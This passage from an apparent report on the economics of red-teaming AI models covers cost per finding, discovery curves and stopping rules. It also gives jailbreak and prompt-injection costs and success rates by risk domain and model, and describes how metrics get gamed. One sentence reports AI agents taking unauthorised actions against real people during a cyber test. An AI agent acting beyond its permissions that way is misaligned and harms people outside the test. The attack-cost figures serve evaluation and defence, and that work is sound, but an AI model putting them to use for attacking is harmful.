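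The $500 is a rough figure because it is based on only four types seen once, and it also depends on how reviewers sort the failures. If a reviewer splits a type seen twice into two types, the number seen once rises from four to six, and the expected cost falls to $333. A judge's false alarms can also lower the expected cost, because a stray error often looks like a rare type of failure. The rare types are therefore worth confirming before they are counted.

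If every type has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but undiscovered types may remain. The estimate can also be low when many problems remain. A thousand unknown failures that each occur once in a million attempts together have about a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one attempt, but a chatbot's millions of users would encounter many of them.

#### Testers who learn

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source. This is roughly true when a program keeps generating prompts from fixed instructions without using the replies. When a person changes tactics after each reply, the assumption fails, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

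Suppose a red-teamer discovers that the parcel bot accepts any claim of identity, then spends the next 200 attempts on variations of that trick. These attempts increase the number of tests without adding any failure types seen only once, so the estimated chance of finding a new type falls. Testing a different subject might still reveal one immediately.

Another red-teamer might move on after each success, so each of the 12 types appears exactly once. The estimate is then 12 in 1,000, and the expected cost of the next type is $167, the same as the average. That figure would be the same even if the red-teamer had run out of ideas.

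Böhme tested the approach on AFL, a fuzzer that adapts by building on inputs that reach new code. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the tests accumulated. This is encouraging for using the estimates with attack programs that adapt gradually. It is weaker support for using them with people or language models, which can switch to an entirely different strategy in a single attempt.

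One remedy is to temporarily freeze the attack program and measure the rate directly. The team could make 500 more attempts at $2 each and count the types it hasn't seen before. Two new types would again suggest a cost of about $500 each. That figure would apply only to the frozen program, and the check itself would cost $1,000.

### What further findings cost security agents

In October 2026, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos) tested NeuroSploit, a harness that directs a language model through a cyberattack, on a practice company network with 31 planted vulnerabilities. The table shows results for three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

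| Model | Model cost | Findings | Average cost per finding | Cost of each further finding, compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $72.30 | 27 | $2.68 | |
| Opus 4.7 | $89.70 | 29 | $3.09 | $8.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | $112.40 | 31 | $3.63 | $11.35 |

The four findings added between the first row and the last cost $40.10, or about $10 each. That is nearly four times the average cost of the first 27, but the overall average rises by less than a dollar.

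The $10 figure is the right one for a team choosing between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 before spending anything. A team that had already run Opus 4.6 and wanted the four missing findings would have to pay for the whole Opus 4.8 run, or $28.10 per missing finding. The table compares separate runs by different models, so neither figure shows what would have happened if Opus 4.6 had kept running.

Price differences between models also affect the result. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 cost $80.40 and matched Opus 4.8 on precision and on coverage of attack techniques. If it also found all 31 vulnerabilities, as those results suggest, it would have found four more than Opus 4.6 at an added cost of about $2 each. Spending more didn't guarantee more findings, since Opus 4.8 without the harness cost $148.60 and found only 18.

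dos Santos also compares the harness with a junior human tester. At $150 an hour, 8 to 16 hours of work would cost $1,200 to $2,400, roughly 10 to 21 times as much as the harness. The paper calls this comparison "illustrative rather than definitive", because people also provide judgement, communication and advice on repairs, and a deliberately vulnerable network makes automated tools look better than they would on a real one. The human hours are also an estimate, and the harness figure covers only the model bill. Even taken at face value, the comparison concerns the average cost of finding planted flaws, and a company with a well-tested network would care more about the cost of the next one.

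### Money spent where nothing turned up

In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give enough detail to draw a real discovery curve. Their system uses language models to look for suspicious code and write inputs that crash it. They tested it on 40 known bugs from a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. One program contained five of the bugs.

| Spent so far | Bugs found | Average cost per bug | Cost of the latest bug |
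|---|---|---|---|
| $6.12 | 1 | $6.12 | $6.12 |
| $11.28 | 2 | $5.64 | $5.16 |
| $18.75 | 3 | $6.25 | $7.47 |
| $18.92 | 4 | $4.73 | $0.17 |
| $348.65 | 4 | $87.16 | Over $329 without a fifth |

The early results did not show that the yield was about to fall. After $18.92 of spending, the latest bug had cost only 17 cents, and the average cost per bug was at its lowest, $4.73. A team that stopped there could have reported that average, but the full campaign cost $87.16 per bug.

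Over the whole test, the system found 36 of the 40 bugs for $1,785.60, or $49.60 each. More than half of that money, about $945, went to two scans that never found their bug and to further testing of two programs after the system had found its last bug in them.

The average also depends heavily on the spending limits, which were $150 for a scan of recent changes to a program and $400 for a scan of the whole program. If Sheng and colleagues had stopped every scan at $100, their recorded costs imply that the system would have found 32 bugs for about $1,036, or $32 each. With the higher limits they used, it found four more bugs for about another $750, or $187 per additional bug. That $187 is a better guide to the value of the extra budget than either average, though it is based on only four bugs.

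Reported results can also leave out spending that found nothing. In a later deployment on real software, the same system had a budget of about $200 per project, adjusted for the number of fuzzers available. The results table lists 41 previously unknown bugs in 19 projects (the abstract gives 29 in 12). Dividing 19 budgets of $200 by 41 bugs would give about $93 per bug, but every project in the table had at least one bug, so this figure would exclude any project that used up its budget without finding one.

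In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) ran their agent system, MAPTA, on ten popular open-source web applications and found 19 vulnerabilities in six of them. The costs in their table add up to about $36.75, or $1.93 per vulnerability. That total includes $7.74 for the four applications where MAPTA found nothing. Leaving them out would reduce the cost per vulnerability to $1.53.

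The most expensive assessment cost $8.02 and found one vulnerability, while the cheapest cost $1.57 and found six. David and Gervais write that some of the most expensive assessments found nothing, but in their table the four without findings each cost $2.11 or less. Either way, the cost of assessing one application is a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities the next assessment will find.

MAPTA also attempted 104 hacking challenges and solved 80. The median cost was $0.073 for a solved challenge and $0.357 for an unsolved one. David and Gervais suggest giving up after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds. Such limits would save money on challenges MAPTA would not solve, but they would also cut off some successes, since four of the 80 solved challenges took more than 40 calls.

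David and Gervais chose those limits using the same 104 attempts, so the limits may work less well on new challenges. They also acknowledge that hard challenges take more effort and fail more often, so the correlation between high spending and failure doesn't show that spending more is useless.

### Comparing methods at equal budgets

A method that finds only shallow problems can have a low average time per discovery. Sheng and colleagues tested their system without the component that aims the fuzzing at suspicious code. The reduced version averaged two minutes per successful discovery, compared with 12 minutes for the full system on recent changes and 18 on whole programs. But it found only 19 of the 40 bugs and none of the 12 they classed as hard, while the full system found 36, including nine hard ones.

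Anyone comparing two methods should therefore give both the same budget, in the same unit, and count everything each method used, including what it used after its last finding. Because discovery curves can cross, it helps to compare the methods at several budgets. The reduced version of FuzzingBrain, for example, might be the better choice for a team with ten minutes but a bad one for a team with four hours. Both methods also need to start on the same version of the system. If problems found by one method are fixed before the other starts, the second will have fewer easy problems to find.

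Comparing two methods at equal budgets can still understate the gap between them. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds one finding, and Method A finds 10 problems for $1,000 while Method B finds 11. B finds only 10% more, but A would need another $1,000 to match it. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing the time each fuzzer takes to find the same bugs. That comparison leaves out bugs that only one method can find, so it is best to report the count at equal budgets as well.

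The results also apply only to the kind of task tested, since Kassianik and colleagues found that a larger budget may help with attacking but not with defending. Where a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, it only increases the amount spent on each success.

### When to stop

A team should stop using a method when the next distinct finding is likely to cost more than it is worth. The cost should include review and repair, as in Microsoft's rule for fuzzing. In the Good-Turing example, the next new type of failure costs about $500 to find. If reviewing and fixing it would cost another $800, the team should continue only if it values the finding at more than $1,300. That value varies by risk, so a single threshold for the whole campaign would be too low for some risks and too high for others.

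Teams should set the stopping rule before testing starts. A team that stops just after a lucky finding will report a low average spend per problem, and one that stops at the first quiet stretch may miss a problem it was close to finding. Publishing the amount spent since the last finding helps readers notice when a team stopped just after a success.

One simple rule is to stop testing once the team has spent twice as much since the last finding as it had spent up to that point. If each doubling of the budget adds one finding, the next finding should cost as much as all the spending up to the last one, so the rule allows twice the expected cost. On the whole-program scans in Sheng and colleagues' test, the rule would have saved about $617 without missing a bug. Stopping when spending since the last finding merely equaled the earlier spending would have missed one. The factor of two comes from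 these same results, so the rule needs testing on other campaigns. It also doesn't apply until the first finding, so a team still needs an overall spending limit.

A team should try a different method before giving up on the system. When Sheng and colleagues removed the agent that screens suspected bugs, their system found only 30 of the 40 bugs, but these included the fifth bug that the full system had missed after spending more than $329 looking for it.

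## Separate figures for each risk category and threat model

A team that tests for several risks has to report the results for each risk separately, because adding them together can reverse a comparison. For example, two testers might each spend 100 hours testing the same chatbot for both general harms, such as abusive replies, and help with biological weapons.

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
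| General harms | 45 findings in 90 hours (0.50 an hour) | 6 findings in 10 hours (0.60 an hour) |
| Biology | 1 finding in 10 hours (0.10 an hour) | 18 findings in 90 hours (0.20 an hour) |
| Pooled | 46 findings in 100 hours (0.46 an hour) | 24 findings in 100 hours (0.24 an hour) |

Tester B finds problems faster in both categories, yet A's pooled rate is almost twice B's because A spent most of the time in the category where problems are common, while B spent most of it in biology, where they are scarce. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Bonuses based on the pooled rate would reward A for avoiding biology.

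Calculating an uncertainty for the pooled rates would make the comparison more misleading. If the testers were equally fast, totals as far apart as 46 and 24 would occur only about 1% of the time, so a standard significance test would favour A. The category counts support a much weaker conclusion. At B's rate for biology, A would average two findings in ten hours and have a 41% chance of one or none. Chance could explain the gap in general harms just as easily. The testers may be equally good and differ only in how they divided their hours between the categories.

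A fair comparison applies both testers' rates to the same split of hours between categories. With 50 hours in each category, A would find 30 problems and B would find 40. B would find more under any split, because B finds 0.1 more problems per hour in both categories. If each tester had the higher rate in one category, the ranking would depend on the split, and a manager would need the separate rates to decide which tester to assign to each category.

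Real counts can be far more lopsided. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports "dozens of vulnerabilities" from biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from an exercise on AI agents with Gray Swan. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the larger number came from 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models, or about one success in 29. If AISI's biosecurity work found 50 vulnerabilities, they would make up less than 0.1% of the combined total, and doubling them would barely change the pooled figure.

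### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the best-known evidence that effort varies between risk categories. It measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The first row below comes from AISI's trends report. The next two come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of the red team, who calls time a "pretty rough metric".

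| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The fortyfold difference, which has attracted the most attention, is hard to interpret. It compares one time for each of two unnamed systems, in one of the most heavily defended categories. For the first system, the experts used an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the work of inventing it. For the second, they had to develop a new attack. Recent models from different providers can also differ tenfold, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap reflects progress over time without knowing which systems were tested.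 The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an increase "between model generations", a much broader claim than two systems and one category can support.

The comparison within one model is cleaner because the team and the system stay the same. Davies attributes the gap to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards against a narrow set of biological requests. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category. AISI also suggests that categories with few harmless uses are easier to defend, since blocking them inconveniences fewer people. A team that reported only one jailbreak time for this model would probably report ten minutes and overlook nearly all the safeguards the developer had built.

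Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also need separate figures. An attacker can cheaply train away their refusals and switch off any monitoring around them. AISI's experts broke these models much faster than well-defended closed ones, although they broke some poorly defended closed models just as fast.

Newer results from Gray Swan also show a gap, under a different threat model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The attackers did not work with the weights directly, so the figures are relevant to a company that runs an open model in its own product, but much less relevant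 to someone worried about a criminal downloading one.

#### Newer figures

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a more recent time from AISI, whose experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Ten minutes is therefore no longer a safe guess for every harm outside biology, though one time for one model doesn't establish a trend.

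The FAR.AI leaderboard gives dollar figures for five domains. Timm and colleagues estimated what two kinds of attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The first tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and fully tests only the promising ones. The second tests every candidate on about a hundred requests.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
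|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was over $14,200 in every domain. FAR.AI's headline figure of about $58 for Grok covers a jailbreak in any domain and is calculated differently, so it isn't an average of the per-domain figures. A reader who saw only the headline figure would not learn that Grok's defences held in biology.

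Biology may appear more resistant to jailbreaks partly because the automatic judge missed 33% of the real jailbreaks there, compared with 11% in cyber. If those misses were random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, usually falling short of the 75% needed to count as universal. An attack that worked on every cyber request would score about 89%.

The misses can't be entirely random, because the scoring also missed 27% in explosives, where some attacks did qualify. Strong attacks are probably easier to recognise than marginal ones. Still, the biology error rate is based on only 60 labelled successes. Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect comparisons between models, but comparisons between domains should be checked separately.

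### Attackers limited by cost and attackers limited by exposure

A risk category is only half of a stratum. The threat model decides which cost matters, and for some attackers it isn't money.

Price is the main barrier for the criminals Irregular describes, who can retry freely against many targets. They can afford an attack that costs $100 or even $1,000, and defenders have to detect it among many failed attacks and ordinary traffic. Irregular thinks AI could make the biggest difference for these criminals, since well-funded experts can already attack specific targets without it.

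An attacker whose first failure may alert the target needs a different figure. Suppose a criminal and a spy can choose between two methods.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 40% |
| Cost per attempt | $4 | $400 |
| Expected cost per success | $200 | $1,000 |
| Chance of success within three attempts | 6% | 78% |

The criminal should choose X, which costs a fifth as much per success, but the spy should choose Y. A test that reported only expected cost would mislead the spy's targets about which method is the bigger threat to them.

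The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the chance of detection. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failure exposes the attacker and ends the campaign. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back at the start, so the chance of eventual success, *S*, satisfies

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

which gives

*S* = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

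If nobody notices a failure, *d* is zero and both methods eventually succeed. If one failure in ten exposes the attacker, method X has a 17% chance of success and Y has an 87% chance. If one in two does, the chances fall to 4% and 57%. Better detection can therefore be a strong defence against cheap, unreliable attacks, even if it doesn't change the success rate of a single attempt.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because some providers try to detect and ban malicious users. A bounty hunter with a special account may send thousands of prompts where an ordinary user would have been banned after twenty. The tester should record when a ban would have come. Otherwise, the published figure will describe an attacker whom nobody is monitoring, such as someone running an open-weight model at home.

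A threat model also has to specify whether the attacker can send one prompt or several. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers tests of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate, at about 8%. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points, so a buyer could choose a different model depending on which rate the vendor published.

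Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88%. Each stratum should therefore be specific to a configuration as well as a model.

### The tester's cost and the attacker's cost

Even with the right threat model, the tester's bill isn't the attacker's. They differ in four main ways.

| | Tester | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Often free, with high limits and help from the developer | Pays the normal price, or uses stolen accounts |
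| Tooling | Builds a harness and has to contain it | Builds, buys or copies tools and may skip containment |
| Skill | Usually a specialist | Anyone from a novice to a state team |
| Exposure | Has permission | Risks bans, detection and prosecution |

AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts' seven hours to develop a similar attack. But once someone has published an attack, a novice may need only minutes to copy it.

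Small differences in method also change the figures. In FAR.AI's estimates, skipping the screening step multiplied the cost by 5 to 11 and changed how the domains ranked by cost. For Gemini, chemical jailbreaks were the cheapest to find with screening, but without it, explosives jailbreaks and radiological and nuclear jailbreaks were both cheaper. Both estimates assume an attacker who wants a reliable, reusable jailbreak and pays to confirm it, whereas someone who needs only one answer could stop much sooner.

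Some of a tester's largest expenses are for precautions that an attacker doesn't need. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring after its agents took unauthorised actions against real people during a cyber test. Several teams worked on the changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter controls may also make its tests less realistic and make the attack look more expensive than it is.

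Developers work on a scale that few attackers could match. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the company used over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is more than $1 million. Dividing this total by the number of jailbreaks found would not give the cost of an attack, because the developer wants to find as many jailbreaks as possible, while an attacker needs only one.

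If a tester publishes queries, compute and expert hours separately for each stratum, readers can make the conversion using their own prices and allow for a slower or better-equipped attacker. Irregular recommends adding a buffer for attackers who have better tools than the evaluator.

### Drawing the strata

Strata need to be narrow enough to avoid the problem of testers A and B, but not so narrow that they contain almost no findings. Five risk categories, three kinds of attacker and two kinds of access make 30 combinations, so a campaign with 24 findings would leave many of them empty.

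Two groups of tests belong in separate strata if they face different safeguards, involve attackers with very different resources, or concern potential harm on a different scale. Otherwise the team can merge them. Timm and colleagues combined radiological and nuclear threats because the two share some risk pathways, technical concepts and safeguards. AISI warns that protection can be uneven even within a category, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Recording results for each request is therefore sensible, because it lets others split a stratum later.

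The budget also limits the number of strata. If testing finds no problems in a stratum, then by the rule of three a team can claim that findings there cost "more than $4,000" each only if it has spent at least $12,000 on that stratum. A $60,000 budget covers five strata at that level.

The team should choose the strata before testing. Otherwise it could later merge a stratum where it found no problems with one where it found some, which would hide the null result. A report might look like this, with invented figures:

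| Risk and threat model | Spent | Critical | Serious | Minor | Cost per distinct finding | Spent on campaigns with no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, stranger with a free account | $6,000 | 0 | 4 | 8 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Fraud, criminal with many accounts | $12,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Hacking, skilled criminal with tools | $15,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
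| Biology, novice with a free account | $12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Biology, trained biologist | $15,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| All | $60,000 | 3 | 9 | 12 | $2,500 | $36,000 |

The pooled cost of $2,500 doesn't describe any of the five strata. It is also easy to manipulate. If the team moved the $12,000 for testing the novice threat model in biology to personal data, and findings there still cost $500 each, the pooled cost would halve to $1,250. The team would look twice as efficient even though it had stopped checking whether a novice could get help with a biological weapon.

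The severity columns need grades that exclude how hard the flaw was to find, since the cost column covers that. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scheme for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The scheme scores severity by how much capability a jailbreak adds and how widely it works, and likelihood by how easy it is to discover and deploy. It then combines the two scores into a single rating. Dividing that rating by cost would count ease of discovery twice, so the table should use only the severity score. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

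### Where the next dollar should go

The table shows what past money bought. To divide new money, a team can estimate

expected harm averted by the next dollar = chance that it buys a new finding × severity × chance that the fix works

The next dollar should go to the stratum where the chance that it buys a finding, multiplied by the finding's severity, is highest. That chance is one divided by the marginal cost of a finding. Severity is the expected harm, in dollars, if nobody fixed the flaw, accounting for the chance that somebody exploits it. As testing continues in that stratum, the marginal cost rises until another stratum becomes the better choice.

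Suppose the team makes these estimates after the campaign above.

| Stratum | Cost of the next finding | Expected harm if unfixed | Chance that the fix works | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | $2,000 | $20,000 | 90% | $9 |
| Fraud | $4,000 | $100,000 | 60% | $15 |
| Hacking | $10,000 | $500,000 | 50% | $25 |
| Biology, trained biologist | $100,000 | $5 million | 50% | $25 |

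Personal data has the cheapest findings and the most reliable fixes, but it comes last.

The chance that a fix works usually gets too little attention. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the chance is close to zero, because the developer can't patch their copies. Testing such a model can therefore avert far more harm before release than after.

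Severity should also exclude whatever an attacker could easily get elsewhere. If one company fixes a jailbreak for chemical weapons, a user may switch to a competitor's model that costs $102 to break. The fix still helps if the competitor's model is less capable. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme similarly gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing models and tools.

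### A minimum for rare and extreme harms

The tie between hacking and biology depends on an uncertain probability. The $5 million figure for biology assumes a catastrophe that would cost $50 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the flaw would lead to one. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, biology would avert $250 of harm per dollar and easily come first, while at 1 in 100,000 it would avert $2.50 and come last. Nobody has data that could show which probability is right.

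The cost of the next finding is almost as uncertain. The $15,000 campaign produced one finding, which gives a 95% range of about $2,700 to $590,000 per finding. With both uncertainties combined, the harm averted per dollar could be anywhere from about 40 cents to more than $9,000. The team can still use the rule to choose between personal data and fraud, where it has some experience, but not to rank biology.

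Setting budgets by estimated yield can also become self-confirming. If a stratum produces no findings, the team lowers its yield estimate and cuts the budget, so it finds even less and may not notice if a new release weakens the safeguards. The formula also assigns no value to a null result, although a developer may need one to decide whether a release is safe.

These are good reasons to set a minimum spend for extreme harms before applying the rule to the rest of the budget. Irregular's advice to spend in proportion to potential damage would also direct more money to extreme harms, but applying it strictly would go too far. With the harms in the last table, biology would receive about $53,400 of a $60,000 budget and personal data about $210, far too little to find the next personal data problem.

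The team can instead base the minimum on the attacker it most wants to rule out. Suppose that attacker has $1,000 to spend and is as efficient as the tester. To claim with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the team would have to spend about $58,000, nearly the whole budget, without a finding. If the tester is ten times as efficient as the attacker, $5,800 is enough.

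The $12,000 that the team spent on novices in biology implies that a novice with $1,000 has at most a 22% chance of success if the novice is as efficient as the tester, or 2.5% if the tester is ten times as efficient. Before the team sets a minimum, it needs evidence about this difference in efficiency, perhaps from a small group of novices who try the same task under supervision, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous requests.

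The staff responsible for each category will want a minimum budget, and if they all get one, no money will be left to allocate by the rule. A team can also waste its minimum by repeating a weak test that it knows the model will pass. It makes sense to reserve minimums for harms that are irreversible or could kill many people, to review them at each major release, and to spend part of the money on testers and methods the team hasn't used before.

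## When a low cost per finding misleads

Software companies have used cost per defect since the 1960s to judge whether work on quality pays for itself. Capers Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, calls it a harmful measure because it is always lowest where there are the most bugs. Likewise, a low cost per finding in an AI system may only mean that the system has many problems.

### Jones's argument

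Jones imagines a program that goes through six rounds of testing. In every round, staff spend 16.5 hours writing test cases and 9.9 hours running them, and each defect they find takes five hours to repair. At $75.75 an hour, a round costs $2,000 plus $378.75 per defect, so

cost per defect = ($2,000 ÷ defects found) + $378.75

| Round | Defects found | Total cost | Cost per defect |
|---|---|---|---|
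| Unit test | 50 | $20,937.50 | $418.75 |
| Function test | 20 | $9,575.00 | $478.75 |
| Regression test | 10 | $5,787.50 | $578.75 |
| Performance test | 5 | $3,893.75 | $778.75 |
| System test | 3 | $3,136.25 | $1,045.42 |
| Acceptance test | 1 | $2,378.75 | $2,378.75 |

A defect appears to cost almost six times as much in the last round as in the first, although every repair takes the same five hours. Jones kept the hours constant to illustrate the effect, so the table is not data. He adds that time studies of real repairs show little variation between stages, with some exceptions. If he is right, fixed costs explain much of the popular claim that a bug costs 100 times as much to fix after release as in early development.

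The same thing happens when a model becomes safer. Suppose the parcel company runs one campaign on each of four successive versions of its chatbot. Preparing and running the tests costs $10,000 each time, and reviewing and fixing each distinct finding costs $1,000.

| Version | Distinct findings | Total cost | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $50,000 | $1,250 |
| 2 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
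| 3 | 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 4 | 0 | $10,000 | Undefined |

Between versions 1 and 3, the company's bill falls by 78% and its customers' data becomes safer, but the cost per finding rises almost ninefold. A manager who wanted a low cost per finding could get it by releasing another chatbot as bad as version 1. Version 4 has no cost per finding. Jones makes the same complaint about software with no defects, which still costs money to test.

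In Jones's table, the average cost per defect rises because the cost of preparation is spread over fewer defects, though none is harder to find or fix than any other. In a discovery curve, the marginal cost rises because later problems are harder to find. Since an average can rise for either reason, testers should publish the fixed cost separately. Leaving it out would be worse, because Jones points out that preparing and running tests can make up more than half the cost of quality, and that without these costs nobody could fairly compare testing with other ways of finding defects, such as code inspection by colleagues.

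Jones goes too far when he calls the increase in cost per defect artificial. The parcel company paid $11,000 to learn about one problem in version 3, and a manager deciding whether to repeat the campaign needs to know that. His argument works best against using the figure to measure the quality of the product or the testers.

### The share of problems found before release

Jones prefers a measure called *defect removal efficiency*:

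defect removal efficiency = defects removed before release ÷ all defects, including those found afterwards

*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) gives an example in which developers find 90 defects and customers report another 10, for a score of 90%. The measure doesn't fall just because a product gets better. A team that finds 40 of the 50 problems in a bad chatbot and a team that finds 4 of the 5 in a good one both score 80%. At the parcel company's costs, the first team would spend $1,250 per finding and the second would spend $3,500.

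The drawback is that somebody has to count the defects that testers missed. Jones waits 90 days after release before calculating the score, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to release. An industry group that collects the same statistic waits 30 days and gets higher scores, because customers have had less time to report defects. Repairs can also introduce new defects. In most rounds, Jones's worked example subtracts these from the defects remaining, when it should add them.

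Counting missed problems is even harder for AI safety. Unlike a customer whose word processor crashes, someone who has talked a chatbot into helping with a weapon has no reason to report it. Suppose a team finds 45 problems before release and users report five more, so the team scores 90% for the share of problems it caught. If misusers have found another 45 without reporting them, the true score is 47%. The developer can pay outside testers to look for those problems after release, but then the score depends on how hard they look, and a developer that stopped looking and received no complaints would score 100%.

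People can manipulate this measure too. TechWell's *Are Your Metrics Causing Unintended Consequences?* (2014) describes test managers who found reasons not to count bugs they had missed, such as an inadequate test environment.

### When the figure becomes a target

When pay or reputation depends on a number, people tend to improve the number. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, borrow two terms for the damage. A measure causes *distortion* if it gives people an incentive to make the number look better instead of doing what the organisation needs, and *dysfunction* if they end up contributing less than they would have without measurement.

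Testers can lower their cost per finding by choosing easy categories, splitting one problem into several, or stopping early. The longer test of the parcel chatbot cost $364 per distinct finding. If the testers had stopped at $500 and reported each of their first five problems as two, they could have claimed $50 per finding, but they would have missed the other six problems.

Ordinary software testing has documented cases of all three. In the magazine Software Testing & Quality Engineering (1999), Cem Kaner recalls assigning one talented tester to look only for defects serious enough to block a release. That tester reported as few as four bugs a month, while his eleven colleagues reported between 25 and 150 each. If each tester cost $6,000 a month, his bugs cost up to $1,500 each and theirs $40 to $240. But he found at least one release-blocking bug in most weeks, often the only one, and these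 discoveries delayed an unreliable product's release for six months. A manager who ranked the testers by cost per bug would have moved him to easier work. Kaner and Bond add that a manager can make any tester look brilliant by assigning them a part of the program full of bugs.

*Larry's rules of software engineering #2*, a blog post by a Microsoft developer, gives an example of splitting. A window contains a spelling mistake and a misaligned box. Most testers would file one report, but a tester who is judged on bug counts files two. That does little harm by itself. Testers do more harm when they dispute every report that a developer rejects, because only bugs marked "fixed" count towards their total.

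Testers also manipulate the timing of bug reports. Kaner and Bond describe teams that slowed down before major deadlines so the number of new bugs would fall on schedule. At one company, staff wrote bugs on sticky notes and kept them out of the tracking system until the official count was low enough, and some of the notes were lost. CMCrossroads' *It's Not About the Bugs* describes testers, paid by bug count, who noticed ambiguities in a specification but said nothing until the developers had written the code, then reported the resulting bugs. A red-teamer who spots a gap in a planned safeguard has the same incentive to keep quiet until the model is ready to test.

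People who benefit from a low count have an incentive to merge separate problems into one finding. *The Darker Side of Metrics* (Hoffman, 2000) describes a company that marked 25 bug reports as duplicates of a single new one, although they shared only the part of the program they concerned. An AI developer that advertises how expensive its model is to break would have a similar reason to merge findings.

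Bug bounties reward individual findings. When curl ended its bounty, the project wrote that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Google also paused a bounty for open-source software because most of the automated reports it received were invalid, according to ITPro. curl had tried other remedies first. LWN reports that when a form asked people to declare their use of AI, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, and that people could get around a ban by opening a new account. The reports to curl got better after the rewards ended, but AI tools were also improving at the time, so ending the rewards may explain only part of the improvement.

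Most of this evidence consists of practitioners' recollections. Hoffman altered details to protect the companies and sometimes combined several into one story. Kaner took part in the workshop where Hoffman first presented these cases, so their accounts aren't fully independent. The accounts show that such gaming happens, but not how often. Most of the cases involve bug counts rather than costs, but that matters less, because a tester on a fixed salary who reports twice as many bugs halves the cost per bug.

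#### Severity weights and fixed scopes

Defenders of cost per finding can reply that better rules would prevent most of this. Severity weights make trivial findings count for little. A fixed scope sets which categories to test and how much to spend on each, so testers can't switch to easier categories or stop after a lucky start.

Fixed scopes are a more convincing remedy than severity weights, because an outsider can check from the accounts whether the testers followed them. Testers often set the severity grades themselves, as the Microsoft post warns. Another Microsoft post advises managers to judge testers by how much they have improved the developers' work, not by the number or severity of the bugs they find.

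Neither remedy stops testers from splitting one problem into several findings, so someone with no stake in the count should decide which findings to merge. A fixed scope can prevent a tester from following an unexpected lead. The team could set aside part of the budget for such leads and exclude that money and any resulting findings from the published figure.

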